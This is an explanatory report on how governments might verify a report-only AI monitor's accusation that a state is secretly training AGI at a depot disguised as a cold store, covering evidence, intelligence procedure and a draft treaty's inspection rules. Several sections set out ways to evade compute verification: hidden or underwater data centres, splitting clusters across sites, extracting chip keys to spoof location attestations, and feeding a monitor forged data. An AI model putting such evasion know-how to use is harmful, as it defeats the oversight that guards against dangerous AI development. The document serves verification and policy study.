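# How governments would weigh and verify an AI monitor's accusation of covert AGI development

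## What an AI monitor would be, and where its report would go

An AI monitor is an AI system that gathers and analyses signs of forbidden AI development and reports its findings to people, but has no power to act on them. The idea is part of proposals for preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. No such monitor exists, but if one did, governments would have to decide whether to believe its reports.

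Suppose a few dozen states have agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size. The monitor sends the same report to several of their governments, warning that a site in another member state, officially a cold-storage depot, holds about five thousand AI chips and has been training a forbidden system for three weeks. The report gives the site's coordinates, lists the signs that led the monitor to this conclusion and puts its probability at 90 per cent. The accused government answers that the building stores frozen fish. The monitor has in effect accused it of running a covert AGI project, meaning work towards AGI that a state hides from others in breach of an agreement or of a limit it has declared.

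### Why anyone proposes one

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. The treaty is aimed mainly at AI far beyond human ability, but it would stop progress before AGI that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues doubt that a partial halt would last. They roughly estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. The halt therefore has to cover everyone. Because the parties do not trust each other, the draft relies heavily on verification to assure each of them that the others are not cheating.

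Checking is feasible because of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and engineers measure it in operations (FLOP). The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

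An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that rate, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, while the five thousand in the imaginary depot would need less than five days. A state in a hurry therefore needs a great many chips, which are hard to buy, house and power without leaving traces.

Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find the chips by combining such traces. The sources they list include supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, open sources, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a place that another party suspects). An AI monitor, which nobody has built, would take over part of this work. One hope is that it could read every customs record and satellite image every day, which no office of human analysts could do. Another is that it could read records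 that a state would never show a foreign inspector, and release only a conclusion.

The monitor in the example can only report. It cannot cut the depot's electricity, attack its computers or freeze anyone's bank account. This restriction is for safety, because an AI system able to disable data centres in other countries would itself be dangerous, and its mistakes would do damage before anyone noticed them. A report has no effect until somebody believes it, which makes mistakes less dangerous but also means that a correct report is useless until then.

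In practice, a monitor meant only to report could end up with real power. A government might tie an automatic response to the alarm, such as a stop on chip exports to the accused country. Much the same would happen if officials approved every alarm within minutes.

### Who would own it

Whoever owns the monitor decides who may inspect it and what information leaves it. Nobody has run one, so what follows is inference from how states treat each other's intelligence and from what the two leading AI powers have said about working together.

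A monitor owned by a single state would join that state's national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and interception it uses to check on others without their help. Its officials could read the raw data and question the engineers. Everyone else would receive a claim from a foreign intelligence service that might not fully understand how its own system had reached the conclusion.

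A group of states could own the monitor jointly. The United States and China matter most for a limit on AGI. Each would want to examine the code, but would fear that the other had altered it or was using the monitor to learn secrets unrelated to AI limits. There is currently little interest in working together this closely. In September 2026 President Trump said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, according to the Al Jazeera story *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. He was speaking about AI in general, but a shared monitor would require at least some of that openness.

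The remaining candidate is an international body. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and report to a board of member states. Such a body would seem less like one government's tool, though it would depend on its members for money and much of its data. China's stated preferences lean this way. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump, however, has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

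Scher and colleagues suggest combining international and national verification. Their draft gives the governing role to a council that the United States and China would start and others could join. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification, and the draft also supports independent checks by each of the two powers. If this idea were extended to AI monitors, Washington and Beijing could each run one and compare results. Agreement between the two monitors would be stronger evidence than a report from one, provided that they did not draw on the same data or share the same flaws.

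### From alarm to decision

In the depot example, the report has reached a government that neither owns the site nor built the monitor. Intelligence services differ between countries, but the steps below are common enough to use here.

It starts with collection, the gathering of raw material such as photographs, intercepted messages, agents' reports and trade records. The receiving agency notes where the alarm came from, then uses its own national technical means to examine the depot. It orders a satellite pass, perhaps a heat measurement, and a search through messages it has already intercepted. If the monitor worked from the same satellite pictures that the agency now consults, a match between their findings confirms nothing, because the agency would be counting the same evidence twice.

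Next comes all-source analysis, in which analysts who do not belong to any one branch of collection compare all the evidence and look for other explanations. The depot might be a lawful data centre with bad paperwork, a cryptocurrency mine, or a decoy built to embarrass the host country. A monitor's report fits awkwardly at this stage because analysts are used to forming a judgement from separate pieces of evidence, and the monitor would deliver a finished one. They would have to work out which evidence that judgement depends on. If they cannot get that evidence from the system, they can only pass its conclusion upward with a warning or leave it out.

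Then the analysts state how sure they are. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that the claim is true, and the directive ties words to numbers, so "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. The monitor's 90 per cent expresses only likelihood. An analyst who wrote "very likely" because of that figure would still have to say how much confidence to place in the evidence and reasoning behind it, and a monitor that had never encountered a real covert project would have no record of past successes to support that confidence.

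The leader receives a page or two and perhaps a conversation. The leader can then wait, question the accused government privately, demand an inspection, or turn to sanctions, sabotage or force. The choice also depends on the leader's history with the accused state, view of how much harm a crisis would do, and attitude to machines. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting that advice despite evidence that the machine is the better guide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described a risk close to automation bias when he told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He was talking about the battlefield, but one can infer that a president worried about a secret AGI project and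 facing a short deadline would be in a similar position.

Disclosure comes last. A government that wants support from allies or the public has to release some evidence, and whatever it releases can teach the accused state how to hide better. Governments therefore release edited versions, as the United States did before the Iraq war. In this example, unlike with ordinary intelligence, several governments already hold the same report, so they don't have to argue over whether it exists. They may still disagree over how much weight to give it, because a state with its own satellites can test the claim, while a smaller one has to rely on another state's evidence.

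### Where things stand in December 2026

The depot would break no rule at present, because there is no binding international limit on AGI development. A monitor could at most report that a state was doing something it had denied. But the governments that would matter most have started to talk about AI, and since September they have done so at the highest level.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two sides announced a dialogue and a communication channel. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a channel "for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the phrase implies nothing about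 AGI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts, and China's State Council used almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House maintained that the leaders had also agreed on the new term.

According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held a first session before the announcement. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent has said later talks could cover both protocols for AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

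It is unsettled whether a secret training run would count as an "incident". Before the leaders' November meeting, the investor Stephen Wu said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's value depends on how the text defines an incident and on "who sits at each end". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

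Trump's language on AI guardrails has shifted. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China took the same position and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), as Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that the two had agreed to some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) in The Epoch Times. Frudd does not list them. At the meeting, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI always under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

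The most specific result of the talks concerns weapons. Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and he insisted in the same interview that the competition over AI would go on, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks contained this understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, even though this promise is much easier to make than a limit on AGI.

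Relations since then have been mixed. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press story, reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington on 1 December of "smearing" its business environment, in a dispute that followed new American curbs on Chinese firms renting advanced chips abroad. But the two militaries held talks on crisis communication in early November, and Trump and Xi expect to meet this month for the fourth time this year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If an accusation came now, the two governments would be in regular contact but would have no agreed rule for judging it.

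### Three expectations

How governments would receive the report is a matter on which reasonable people can hold quite different views.

- Governments would believe the parts that they could check for themselves, and would use the monitor mainly to learn where to look.
- They would dismiss the report, because it came from a machine they did not control or because believing it would cost too much.
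- They would trust the machine too much, and might punish or attack a state that had done nothing.

The weight a government gives an accusation would depend largely on how much of it the government could confirm with its own satellites and inspectors, rather than taking the monitor's word. It is unclear whether officials under pressure tend to follow a machine's advice or discount it, and whether better evidence can change the mind of a leader who has already decided. The government would also need to estimate how many false alarms to expect when real covert projects are rare, and decide how sure it should be before it acts. A state that suspects the monitor will want to know whether anyone can show that it is honest.

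## What evidence of a secret AGI project a monitor could present

The report on the cold-storage depot reads as a single accusation, but it contains four claims:

- Site: the building holds a large number of AI chips.
- Training: those chips are running a large training job, in which thousands of them work together for weeks to produce one AI model.
- Aim: the people running the job want it to lead to AGI.
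- Knowledge: the country's government knows what they are doing.

If a company had hidden the chips from its own government, the monitor could be right about the site, the training and the aim, but the government's only fault would be not detecting the project.

A monitor's evidence is strongest for a building, weaker for a training job, and weakest for the project's aim. Any government with a satellite can look for a building's walls, power lines and waste heat. A training job runs inside chips, and from outside it resembles other heavy computing. The aim is found in code, plans and people's minds, and what a head of government knows may leave no trace outside a few offices.

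Much of this detail is missing even for sites that nobody hides. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres, lists the Nebraska site as having 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers and the processing power of about 199,000 H100s. Google owns the chips, and the entry names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes Epoch AI's warning that even with a perfect analysis of a data centre, Epoch AI could still be "in the dark about who uses it".

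A monitor could also start from a suspected aim and look for a site. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suspects that a Chinese military complex may hide an AGI data centre. He concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government committed to such a programme would try to conceal it. He is right, but the same argument would apply to any closed military base.

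An agreement can reduce the number of claims a monitor has to establish. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, a training run above 10^24 operations is a violation whatever its purpose, so a monitor would have to establish only the site and the training. Aim and knowledge would still matter to a leader deciding whether to ask about the project privately or impose sanctions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible evidence into six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend mostly on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if states built it fully, could verify compliance without the others, so several together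 would provide backup. The analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for months. It is a RAND working paper and has not been formally peer reviewed.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to the six layers, a category for methods that cover too little or that a determined state could clearly get around. But satellite images are the easiest evidence for a foreign government to check for itself.

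### Buildings, heat and electricity

Epoch AI identifies possible data centres from news, satellite images and earlier research, according to its *Methodology*. Analysts then study commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate power, compute and cost from this evidence. A monitor could follow the same procedure for every large building in a country.

The size of a building reveals little about whether it houses a large AI project. Epoch AI measured the main buildings of Colossus, a very large AI site in Memphis, at 0.07 square kilometres, or about ten football pitches, and some warehouses are as big. Cooling equipment is a better clue, because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat that must be removed. Epoch AI estimates a site's power use from the number and diameter of its cooling fans and the footprint of each cooling unit.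 TechSpot reports that these estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn, so the same fans could serve 5,000 chips or 2,500.

Analysts can also tell whether a site is operating. In Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, the signs are cars parked at the entrances and coloured smears on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades move as the satellite takes its picture. These signs support the site claim but provide almost no evidence about training, because the fans turn for any kind of computing.

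Heat has the same weakness. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared images particularly promising because chips give off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. But the thermal picture described in the news story *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* shows a site with no connection to AGI. SatVu, which released the picture, had probably captured it in 2023, before its HotSat-1 satellite failed in orbit, and was still preparing a replacement. A small state that relied on commercial thermal images might wait a long time for one of the depot.

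Electricity use gives a better idea of scale. Scher and colleagues point out that public satellite images already show the power lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much electricity as a large data centre. They think that probably no large data centre now runs on buried lines. With consumption figures, an analyst could estimate the number of chips, then multiply by their speed and running time to get a rough number of operations. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The host country's grid operator also holds the figures, so a foreign government would need either the host's cooperation or a spy. Scher and colleagues expect that states would share electricity data more readily than most intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

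The general ways to evade such detection are well known. Wasil and colleagues mention putting the data centre underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, and placing it inside a power plant. A cold store would also be a good disguise, because cold stores normally run cooling equipment day and night.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of a seabed cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 MW. It concludes that satellites would probably miss the cluster's heat except in shallow, calm water. Listening for the cluster would work slightly better, but it would be difficult to tell whose noise it was.

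Building and repairing the cluster would be much easier to see. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same skill in making pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable. Repairs would be frequent. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues therefore think an underground site or a disguised factory is more likely. In either case, a monitor would do best watching during construction, while trucks, cranes and cables are still in the open.

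### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

To estimate how many chips are missing, investigators start with the number that factories have made and subtract those at declared sites, those in warehouses and those that have broken down. Scher and colleagues would begin with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server companies such as Dell, and fill gaps with customs and bank data. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in chip imports to a region where no declared data centre needs them.

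*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how far public information can take such an account. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in Chinese hands, and nearly 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of all the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. TechSpot reports 15 per cent as the hidden share, apparently mistaking the share that was located for the share that was not.

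An account like this would have to be extraordinarily accurate to expose the depot, because an error of a tenth of one per cent in the world total is about 20,000 chips, enough for four such depots. Chips can also go missing innocently, through clerical mistakes, unreported breakdowns or resale, and smugglers may have sold them to an ordinary business that wanted cheap computing. The account doesn't show where the missing chips are, so it supports the site claim only if a shipping record or a witness connects them to a particular building. A state could defeat the account by making its own chips, collecting older ones or buying through shell companies. A foreign government could check part of the account without trusting the monitor, because it can demand records from companies on its own territory. The US government, for example, could do this with Nvidia but not with Huawei.

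Several authors would nevertheless rather track chips than search for hidden data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that a state could probably hide clusters of five thousand chips, and that several clusters could work as one. They also note that more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity at the time went to work other than AI. Such a search would therefore lead inspectors to hundreds of irrelevant buildings, some of them running classified government networks. Chips are easier to track from manufacture onwards, because fewer than twenty factories are important to their production.

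Koopmanschap and Barten add that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory those chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. Those older chips, which already number in the millions, are the plan's main weakness.

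These works agree, but they are less independent than they look. Aaron Scher is the lead author of both the draft treaty and the 2024 study, and he and Mauricio Baker advised on the underwater study. I expect governments to have their own experts repeat the analysis before relying on it.

### Records from the chips

The chips themselves could also produce evidence, in the form of attestations. An attestation is a record of what a chip is, where it is or what it ran, which the chip signs cryptographically with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip, so a government could check an attestation without trusting the monitor, though it would still have to trust the chip.

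An attestation of location relies on the speed of light. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty, explains that a chip can exchange signals with several servers, and the delays show roughly where it is. A reply that arrives one millisecond after the server sends its signal cannot have come from more than 150 kilometres away. But if someone extracts the chip's secret key, they can place another device near the server and have it reply as if it were the chip.

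Workload logs could help inspectors check the training claim. Baker and colleagues describe one version in which the chip signs a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Inspectors could then rerun random segments of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results approximately match. Taps on the connections between chips would show whether the traffic matched the declared job, and power sensors would show whether the chips were doing more work than their owner had reported.

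This would be the best evidence of training proposed so far, but most of it would be unavailable for a secret site. The depot's operators would not install a power sensor for foreign inspectors. The monitor might notice that five thousand chips stopped reporting their location in the same month, but their owner could have switched them off, sold them or lost the network connection. Chips sold before the system existed would never have reported their location.

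The hardware is also not ready. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips would withstand a serious attack. They cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technology for protecting data on chips. Separate devices attached to the chips would be easier to secure, but they can only measure the chips from outside, so estimates of the chips' activity would have larger margins of error.

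From outside the building, a monitor would have only cruder methods. Training needs a lot of communication between chips and may have a recognisable pattern of power use, so an AI monitor could learn to classify what a data centre is doing. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult against a state that was trying to disguise its work, unless inspectors had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples. Without such examples from secret projects, a monitor would have to guess based on lawful ones. A government could not check the classification by looking at the data centre, so it would have to test the monitor and make sure that nobody had fed it forged data.

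### Staff, messages and witnesses

Only people and their documents can reveal much about a project's aim or who approved it. A frontier model involves many people, and a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers named publicly and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out many of those who built and maintained the data centres.

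A monitor could look for specialists who change jobs, move to the same town or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor. But an engineer who stops publishing may have joined a company that keeps its methods private, as many AI companies do. A careful state could also let its engineers keep publishing harmless papers. Any government can check publication records itself, but tracking private addresses and travel usually requires an intelligence service.

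Intercepted messages can support all four claims. An order from a minister to finish a training run would be stronger evidence of the state's knowledge than any photograph. An AI monitor would probably be especially good at translating and searching messages in bulk. But people exaggerate, joke and use code names, and a rival may plant a message to be intercepted. The project's staff can also avoid electronic messages altogether.

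Intercepts are also hard to share, since showing one may reveal how the intelligence service obtained it. Baker and colleagues list this difficulty for third parties among the main drawbacks of national intelligence. They suggest that a smaller state might rely on the rivalry between the United States and China, trusting each to catch the other's cheating because it has an interest in doing so. That would help only with violations that a rival wanted to expose.

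A whistleblower may have seen the chips, heard what they were for and met the official who inspected them. Governments can question such a witness directly, so the monitor's own reliability matters less. Scher proposes anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for the witness's family. He models this on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards may also attract people who lie, and an honest technician may be mistaken about a machine's purpose, particularly if managers told each team only what it needed to know. A state could try to prevent leaks by employing a small group and watching it closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, which would make it harder to silence someone.

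Interviews can expose a lie when several people's accounts contradict each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. It also allows challenge inspections of any facility in a member state, although Scher notes that no state has yet requested one. Polygraphs would not add much, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

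Even a good witness may know nothing about the national leadership. Baker and colleagues propose assigning responsibility through reporting duties. A government should reasonably discover a violation on its own territory before an international inspector does, so its failure to report one would suggest it was involved. I think this is too harsh as a rule of evidence. The owners of the depot would have hidden the chips from their own government's inspectors as well, and some governments know very little about what happens inside warehouses on their territory.

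### How small a project can become before it disappears

Published estimates of what investigators could find depend heavily on the project's size. The estimates also use different power figures per chip, ranging from 1 to 2 kilowatts per H100, partly because some include more of the surrounding equipment.

| Hidden cluster | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, 150–200 MW | Teague and colleagues: heat hard to detect, construction and maintenance visible | A rich state puts secrecy above cost and speed |
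| 100,000 H100s at one site | Scher and Thiergart: likely detectable | The state does not divide the chips between sites |
| More than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 MW | Koopmanschap and Barten: satellites find it reliably, but may fail below this size | Nobody is deliberately hiding it |
| 5,000 H100s, 6 MW | Scher and Thiergart: a state could probably hide it | The state already has the chips |
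| Fewer than 8 H100-equivalents | Scher: no known method could reliably find them all | The search covers the whole world |

These thresholds describe size, not the probability of detection. Measuring that probability would require one team to hide sites and another to search for them. Wasil and colleagues list as future work a version of this exercise in which experts take turns proposing ways to hide a project and ways to catch it.

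The depot has five thousand chips and uses 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes, so satellites alone might well miss it. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that around 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity, so a cluster of this size could be hidden in many lawful places.

Distributed training, which divides one training job between data centres that may be far apart, makes the problem worse. Google has already trained Gemini models this way. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that needs 100,000 H100s and puts 5,000 in each of 20 places. They suppose the job might cost 30 per cent more, which a state could easily afford. The depot might therefore be the whole project or a twentieth of it, and pictures of the building would not show which. Dispersal matters less to an account of missing chips, because the total missing is the same wherever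 the chips are.

Better algorithms weaken both methods. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. The chips' power draw would then be below the 10 MW at which satellite detection is reliable, and chip accounting would have to detect a diversion of a few thousand chips instead of a hundred thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that site detection fails first as the numbers fall, while tracking new chips becomes more expensive but does not stop working at any particular size. A halt would presumably slow these improvements if it also restricted research, but that restriction would need to be verified too.

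Scher's 2026 paper addresses this question, and its findings are less encouraging. It cites work by Peter Barnett showing that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations, to develop. Both figures are below the draft treaty's monitoring thresholds of sixteen H100s and 10^22 operations. A forbidden research project could therefore use a legal number of chips and run experiments a tenth of the size that would trigger monitoring.

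For a project like this, the monitor might have a message or a witness that revealed the aim, but it would have no suspicious building to report. The situation at the depot was the reverse. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. By his own speculative estimate, a credible criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

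Covert researchers eventually need more compute to test their ideas, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If they borrow a large, monitored cluster for this, inspectors can review the training code for unpublished methods. An unexplained jump in the ability of a country's AI models would be another warning sign, if inspectors could test the models. Neither check works if the whole project stays on secret machines.

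Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and AI is likely to make it harder. Companies are trying to automate their researchers' work, and he expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project that relied on AI researchers would employ few people who could confess, and the AI researchers would need only chips.

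### A dossier on the depot

A monitor's report on the depot might contain the following items, whose details I have invented. I assume, optimistically, that the chips carry working location software. I have graded each item by how well it supports a claim if it is genuine.

| Item | Claim supported | Innocent explanation | Who could check it without trusting the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures show twelve new cooling units, with fans turning on every pass | Site: moderate | The owner has enlarged the freezers | Any government, by buying pictures or using its own satellites |
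| Electricity use rose from 1.5 to 7.5 MW and has stayed there for three weeks | Site: moderate. Training: weak | A cryptocurrency mine or a lawful data centre with bad paperwork | The host government, or a service with access to the grid's records |
| A dealer in a third country bought 5,200 H100s and cannot produce them | Site: weak | Resale or poor bookkeeping | The dealer's government and the manufacturer |
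| Freight records show that the dealer's shipper sent forty crates to the depot | Site: strong when combined with the missing chips | The crates contained refrigeration parts | The customs services along the route |
| The missing chips stopped reporting their location in the same week | Site: moderate | A software fault, or the owner switched them off | Anyone with the signed records and public keys |
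| Thirty engineers have left a state laboratory and stopped publishing | Training: weak. Aim: weak | They joined a private company | Anyone for the publications, an intelligence service for the rest |
| An intercepted message reads "The run is stable, tell the minister" | Training: moderate. Knowledge: moderate | The run is a weather simulation, or a test of the freezers | The service that intercepted it |
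| A former technician describes the racks and says his manager spoke of "general intelligence" | Site: strong. Training: moderate. Aim: moderate | He wants the reward, or the manager was boasting | Any government that can question him |
| The monitor classifies the pattern of power use as AI training | Training: uncertain | The classifier has never seen a real secret project | Nobody, without testing the monitor |

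The case for the site is good. It rests on several kinds of evidence, most of which a government with allies along the shipping route could confirm in a few days. The government should not treat the items as fully independent, because the missing chips, the crates and the lost location signals could all result from one dishonest dealer selling the chips elsewhere.

The evidence of a forbidden training run is much weaker, even if the chips are there. Five thousand H100s running at half speed for three weeks would perform about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, well over the draft treaty's limit. At a tenth of full speed, they would stay just below it. They might also have spent the three weeks on hundreds of unrelated small jobs. The electricity figures could not reliably distinguish these cases, and the intercepted message does not specify the kind of run.

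The government's evidence of the project's aim is one man's memory of a remark and the fact that thirty engineers no longer publish. Its evidence that the state knew is a message about an unnamed minister, who may have thought the discussion was about the weather. The monitor's 90 per cent figure would therefore mean little until the government knew which claim it referred to, because an accusation that requires all four claims to be true cannot be more probable than the least probable of them.

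An inspector with access to the site could confirm within an hour whether the chips were there. To find out what the chips had been used for, the inspector would need the logs, which the operators might have deleted. Even if the logs showed a forbidden training run, someone would still have to identify the minister who authorized it.

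## The view that governments would believe what they can check themselves

People who hold this view expect officials to treat the monitor's report as a lead and believe only what their own people found when they followed it up. An inspector who got into the depot could count the chips within an hour, even if nobody trusted the monitor. Customs officers treat a sniffer dog's alert the same way. Nobody can explain exactly how a dog recognises cocaine, but the officer can check by opening the suitcase.

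The argument is mostly that checking takes little effort compared with the harm that missing a real covert project could do. Looking into the depot takes a satellite pass, some calls to customs services and perhaps a few days of inspectors' time, so a government has reason to look even if it thinks the monitor is usually wrong. It would learn the same thing from the building whether or not it trusts the monitor. Rivals can also share a finding like this more easily than they can share software. If American and Chinese engineers each count five thousand chips in one hall, neither government can easily claim that the other's software fabricated them.

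International inspectors already use secret intelligence as a lead. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drew on satellite images and documents from member states in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment. Intelligence also led the agency to demand a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium. But a lead is of limited use if the state refuses access, as North Korea did in 1993, when it also announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

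### From alarm to finding under the draft agreement

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues contains a procedure that would suit an AI monitor, although they designed it for tips from intelligence services and whistleblowers. A tip goes to the Information Consolidation division, an office in the agreement's technical body that collects what members find out. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other members are not entitled to the same access. The Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries, may invite selected governments to its discussions and show them the sensitive material they need to take part. In the depot example, by contrast, the monitor reports to several governments directly.

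Any member can then raise its concern with the accused state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for such a reply, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter deadline because AI develops quickly. Even so, the depot's chips could pass the treaty's training limit in a little under five days, so a government that first asked for an explanation could receive it after a run of that size had finished.

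A member can also ask the Council for a challenge inspection, which requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The Council may propose one itself after reading the division's analysis. If the Council approves the inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. During that day other members may watch the building, and their officials may search people and vehicles that leave. The accused state and the state that requested the inspection must both accept the inspectors, who may tell the Council only what is relevant to the agreement. Each member has to accept at most twenty inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

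A day is plenty of time to erase the logs but probably too short to empty the depot unnoticed. Five thousand H100s fill about 625 standard eight-chip servers, which together weigh roughly eighty tonnes, and officials would be searching the lorries at the gate. Losing the logs would matter less than one might expect, because the draft forbids anyone to keep more than sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility, whatever they are used for. To establish a breach, inspectors would have to confirm only one of the four claims in the monitor's report, that the chips were there. The draft also tells members to assume that unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence.

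Washington and Beijing would each run their own verification effort, built on their existing intelligence agencies, so they would not have to rely on the inspectors. They would also receive all the technical body's declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Scher and colleagues believe both governments would insist on doing their own analysis. To protect that work, the draft agreement forbids members from interfering with each other's national technical means or deliberately hiding things from them, so disguising a data centre as a cold store would break the agreement. If the two rivals disagreed, smaller members would have to choose whom to trust.

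The procedure is weakest where the Council has to decide, because it acts by consensus and either the United States or China can block any inspection, including one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Both countries accepted that rule for chemical plants but may be less willing to accept it for their most valuable computers. Without it, the draft does not guarantee an on-site inspection when either country is under suspicion.

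The draft's articles on inspections and disputes set no specific penalty for a host that refuses access. Refusal would breach the duty to grant access, and the Council could find a violation. It could then impose extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Each of these steps would again need both Council members to agree.

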